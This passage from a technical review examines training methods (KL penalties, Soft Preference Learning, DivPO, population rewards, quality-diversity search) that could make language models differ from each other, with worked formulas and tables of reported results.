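The forward penalty can also preserve more of the difference between two models than the reverse penalty does, though in the following example most of the difference still disappears. Models A and B from the previous section give three answers with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If we reward both for the first answer with $\beta=0.1$, their total variation falls from 0.30 to almost 0 under the reverse penalty. Under the forward penalty, the best possible model has $\pi(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c-r(y))$, where $c$ makes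 the probabilities add up to 1, and the total variation falls to 0.03.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the reverse penalty in two. It equals a cross-entropy term, which keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, minus the entropy of the model's own answers, which measures their variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$ and leaves $\beta$ for the cross-entropy. The optimum is then

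$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right),$$

and setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary preference training.

Soft Preference Learning gave a better balance of variety and quality than raising the sampling temperature on all nine combinations of measures. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even, and soon produces gibberish. On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10%. But DPO did best on easy and medium problems, more varied models were worse on a single attempt, and quality fell once $\alpha$ became large enough.

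Raising $\alpha$ could make models more alike or more different. If all three answers earn the same reward and $\alpha=2\beta$, the exponent is one half. Model A moves to about (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) and model B to the same probabilities in reverse order, so each model becomes more varied, but the total variation between them falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If the first answer earns a reward of 1 and $\beta=0.25$, doubling $\alpha$ raises the total variation after training from 0.05 to 0.12, because the shared reward has less influence. Slocum and colleagues didn't compare trained models with each other, so neither prediction has been tested.

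DivPO, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but chooses the pairs differently. It samples many answers from the model, scores them, and contrasts the rarest of the good answers with the most common of the poor ones, whereas ordinary DPO would contrast the best answer with the worst. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent people with a first name, a home city and a job, and it named them Astrid more than 10% of the time. When both methods trained on fresh answers throughout, distinct names, cities and jobs averaged 24% of valid answers for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO. When the task was to list five words for a story, DivPO's answers were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower.

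But DivPO defines "rare" separately for each model. If two companies' models both favour Astrid, DivPO pushes both away from that name, and nothing steers them towards different ones. The same doubt applies to broader fine-tuning data. It left more variety after SFT in the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, but they also measured variety only within each model.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

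Companies could reward their models for different things. As the formula for reward training predicts, different rewards can turn two copies of one model into near opposites. How far apart they end up depends on whether the companies' raters have different majorities. Slocum and colleagues show that if a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer to its only rival, ordinary preference training gives that answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta=0.1$:

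| Raters who prefer the answer | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9999% |
| 60% | 98.3% |
| 40% | 1.7% |

Two companies whose raters split 80 to 20 and 60 to 40 would therefore get almost the same model. If the splits were 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, the models would almost always disagree. Collecting ratings from different groups separates models only on questions where the groups' majorities differ, but on those questions it can separate them almost completely.

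Soft Preference Learning can instead make a model reflect the whole population. With $\alpha=1$ and no initial preference, if 80% of raters prefer an answer, the model gives that answer 80% of the time, which represents the minority better. But a second company that sampled the same population would also get an 80 to 20 split, so the method makes each model's answers more varied without making the models different from each other.

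Some evidence from actual models suggests that separate rewards can keep them distinct. In Murthy and colleagues' experiment, two preference datasets generally shifted the same starting models in different directions, though only on a few measured traits. Different tasks can have a similar effect. In one case, the mix of problem types determined which style of reasoning a model kept.

### Rewards that depend on other models

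Rewards for novelty usually compare a model's answers with each other. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards answers that are both good and different in meaning from the model's other answers. This improved both quality and novelty on five benchmarks compared with training on quality alone. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) always rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts more than those that don't, and within each group it gives higher rewards to unusual reasoning. Neither reward depends on what other models do, so two models could develop the same novel answers or reasoning.

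Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, do reward models for differing from each other. They start from an objective for a whole group. If model $n$ has quality $f_n$ and a list of numbers $b_n$ describes its behaviour, the objective is

$$S=\sum_n f_n-\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_if_j}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right),$$

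where $\ell$ sets how close two behaviours must be to count as overlapping. Two models that each solve 42% of problems in exactly the same way score $0.84-0.42=0.42$, no more than one of them alone. If they solve 41% each in very different ways, they score almost 0.82. A small loss of accuracy is worth it if it removes the overlap. The exact objective can even reward a model for getting worse at its task, so the practical method keeps the task reward at full weight.

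The researchers applied this to mathematics problems, training a group of five adapters together. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. They described each adapter's behaviour using four features: Python code, explicit checking, mathematical typesetting and markdown formatting. They tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of the five had written a solution. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

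| Language model | Training | Correct solutions | Author identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Independent | 42.3% | 41% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rewarded for differing | 41.3% | 82% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | Independent | 56.0% | 53% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | Rewarded for differing | 55.0% | 81% |

This is direct evidence that a reward can make language models distinct while lowering accuracy by only about one percentage point. Asking the untrained Qwen model to adopt five different styles changed its writing less and reduced its accuracy more. But the members trained with this reward differed mostly in presentation. As a group, they solved about as many problems as the independently trained members, which suggests that they still mostly failed on the same ones. Hedayatian and colleagues attribute this to the features they chose, since the reward increases only the differences it measures.

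In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) got models to succeed on different problems without measuring diversity. They trained five adapters together. Each gives one answer, and the group succeeds if at least one is right. If $m$ adapters are right, one of them, chosen at random, receives a credit of $1-m/5$. The credit is 0.8 when only one adapter solves the problem, 0.2 when four do and zero when all five do, so an adapter learns most from the problems that the others miss.

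The group solved 80.3% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 74.2% for five attempts by a single adapter. When each adapter in the group gave its most likely answer, only 6.0% of the puzzles were solved by all five, and 44.0% were solved by exactly one. Making the single adapter five times larger didn't help, and five independently trained adapters also did worse than the group. The group's adapters overlapped much more on math word problems. The main drawback was that the group's individual adapters were less accurate than the single one on most tasks.

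Their paper also shows why a single varied model is no substitute for several specialised ones. Suppose there are five ways to solve a problem, and one model chooses evenly among them. Five attempts by that model will cover all five ways only $5!/5^5=3.84\%$ of the time, whereas one attempt from each of five models that specialise in different ways will always cover them.

In both experiments, the members share a frozen language model and its corpus, so different data can't have caused the separation. But neither experiment shows how far a reward could separate large models that companies train in full. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) proposes training copies of one small model for a collective reward, but leaves open whether this would make their errors less correlated.

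### Would agents choose to be different?

Sutskever suggested to Patel that if several agents work on a problem and one sees that the others have already taken a certain approach, it may decide to pursue a different one. He said that trying to be different is the natural response to competition.

Whether agents have a reason to differ depends on how they earn their reward. Suppose one approach to a problem works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, independently of the first. Two agents that take the same approach succeed or fail together. If each earns 1 for solving the problem, regardless of how the other does, both will take the better approach. If a lone winner gets 1 but two winners get 0.5 each, two agents on the better approach expect 0.30 each. An agent that switches to the other approach expects $0.5\times(0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5)=0.35$, so it gains by switching. The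 switch also raises the chance that at least one agent solves the problem from 60% to 80%.

Competition alone doesn't guarantee this, however. If the second approach works only 40% of the time, an agent that switches gets an average reward of 0.28, so both agents stay with the first. Using one agent on each approach would still have raised the pair's chance of success from 60% to 76%. A reward for the group's success would favour the switch in both cases.

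The interview includes no test of the idea. The two experiments with adapters use a similar incentive, but the adapters have no access to each other's solutions. *CORE* (2026) lets several language models share their work, and rewards them for correct answers and for reasoning that overlaps less. But it also shows a successful solution to models that failed and gives a bonus if they then succeed, which could spread that method through the group.

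### How benchmarks, ratings and imitation select models

Companies also choose which models to release and which training recipes to keep, and these choices can make models alike without any change to a loss or reward. Suppose one in five of the models a company could build has a habit that users like, and the company builds ten and releases the one users rate highest. If the habit decides the ratings, the released model will have it 89% of the time. If two companies do this independently, the chance that both released models have the habit is 80%, compared with 4% if each company had built only one model.

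Shared benchmarks can have the same effect. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a model can do well on the usual measures, such as accuracy or win rate, even if it always gives the same answer to a prompt. Those measures also don't reward a company for succeeding where its competitors fail. Sutskever suspects that benchmarks also shape the reinforcement learning tasks.

Companies copying each other's successful recipes would add to this. Sutskever describes the history of AI so far as one company producing an advance and the others scrambling to produce something similar, and he expects their technical approaches to converge eventually. These mechanisms are plausible and consistent with the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. But none of the work covered here measured how much similarity comes from selection, which would require comparing the models companies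 released with those they rejected.

Competition could also push models apart. "Competition loves specialization," Sutskever told Patel. He expects AI companies to occupy different niches, with one company's system best at litigation, for example, and another's at some other complicated work. Each company would have put so much computing power and experience into its specialty that a rival wouldn't want to start from scratch. Patel objected that a company with a sufficiently capable learner could train one copy for every job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was still against it.

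This kind of specialisation might not reduce the similarity that users notice now. A legal model and a medical model could still tell the same joke. They might also fail on the same general questions, because neither company would have a commercial reason to make its model differ there.

### The limit that accuracy sets

Models that are usually right can't differ much in which questions they get right. If two models each have accuracy $a$, above one half, the share of questions that exactly one of them answers correctly is largest when their errors never fall on the same question. It is then $2(1-a)$. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share is

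$$d=2a(1-a)(1-\rho).$$

| Accuracy of each model | Largest possible difference | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 48% | 36.5% | 18.2% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 2% | 1.98% | 0.99% |

At 76% accuracy, a method that pushes models' errors onto different questions could make those errors overlap noticeably less than independent errors would. At 95%, models with independent errors already differ almost as much as they can, and the correlation can't fall below about −0.05. Accurate models therefore can't have strongly negative error correlations when answers are counted only as right or wrong. A method can still reduce a positive correlation, which matters to anyone who relies on a second model to catch mistakes.

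Models have more room to differ on difficult questions. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) sorted 500 mathematics problems by how well the models did on them. On the easiest third, both models in each pair solved exactly the same problems. On the hardest third, two Qwen models differed on 15.1% of problems, with one succeeding and the other failing, while a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4 differed on 16.3%. The sorting makes some of this contrast inevitable, because a problem that one of the models failed is less likely to count as easy. For these two pairs, problem difficulty mattered far more than whether the models came from the same family.

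The limit applies only to whether an answer is right. Two models can give different wrong answers to the same question, and comparing the answers would reveal that something is wrong. They can also reach the same right answer by different methods.

The limit doesn't apply to open-ended requests, because many answers can be equally good. If a request has 100 excellent answers, one model could use only the first 50 and another only the last 50. Both would always give excellent answers, but never the same one. Better models don't have to be more alike on such requests, unless they learn that one of the excellent answers is slightly better than the rest. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that most creative and open-ended tasks reward variety, except in some cases where a user wants answers that fit personal preferences. The case for keeping models distinct is therefore strongest in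 creative work, advice and research ideas, where models can differ without giving worse answers.

### Keeping the best solution in every niche

Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution of each kind, instead of a single overall winner as on a leaderboard. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the user chooses some features of behaviour and divides their possible values into cells. The algorithm makes variations of existing solutions, assigns each one to a cell, and keeps it if it is better than the cell's current solution. For a simulated robot that has to move forward, one cell might contain walkers and another hoppers. The algorithm would keep the fastest hopper it had found, even if every walker were faster.

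This form of selection keeps solutions different by design, but it needs many of them. Four features with ten levels each give 10,000 cells, and each cell would need its own network. According to Hedayatian and colleagues, these searches return thousands of solutions, many of which fail at the task. That is impractical for large language models, so their method trains a small group whose members repel each other. On four simulated robots, it gave the best overall combination of quality and variety.

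Experiments with video games show why independent training may not be enough to keep models distinct. In Seaquest, a submarine game, every independently trained player stayed near the sea floor. Rewarding players for differing from each other pushed some of them into shallower water. In four of five groups, the best player stayed just below the surface and scored higher than all the independently trained ones. So rewarding difference can also lead to a better solution that separate runs all miss.

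A market could imitate this by ranking models separately in many categories. But somebody would have to choose the categories, and nothing would reward models for differing within a category. If the categories were based on style, the models could end up like the adapters, which wrote distinctively but made much the same mistakes.

The options compare as follows:

| Option | What it changes | Evidence of differences between models | Cost |
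|---|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation learning | Adds a penalty for staying close to the group's average | Yes, in small networks that predict numbers | Forcing disagreement can make ensembles of deep networks less accurate |
| Forward KL penalty | Makes it costly to drop answers the starting model gave | None; the formula predicts a small effect | Some accuracy |
| Soft Preference Learning | Weights variety separately from closeness to the starting model | None; the formula allows more or less difference | Worse single attempts, and lower quality at high settings |
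| DivPO | Prefers rare good answers to common poor ones | None; tests covered one model at a time | 6.4% lower quality than DPO in one story task |
| Novelty relative to a model's own answers | Adds variety to the reward | None | One method improved quality as well |
| Separate rewards for groups or tasks | Gives each model its own reward | Partial, on a few traits of two language models | Separate ratings and training runs |
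| Reward for differing from other models | Makes the reward depend on the group's behaviour | Yes, in adapters on one language model, mostly in presentation | About one point of accuracy |
| Credit for solving what others miss | Rewards the group's success | Yes, in adapters on one language model, in which problems they solve | Less accurate individual models on most tasks |
| Agents that see each other's approaches | Lets agents respond to each other | No direct test | Unknown |
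| Specialisation by companies | Lets different models win in different markets | A prediction only | Probably narrower models |
| Quality-diversity search | Keeps the best solution in each niche | Yes, in simulated robots and games | Many networks, a large share of them weak |
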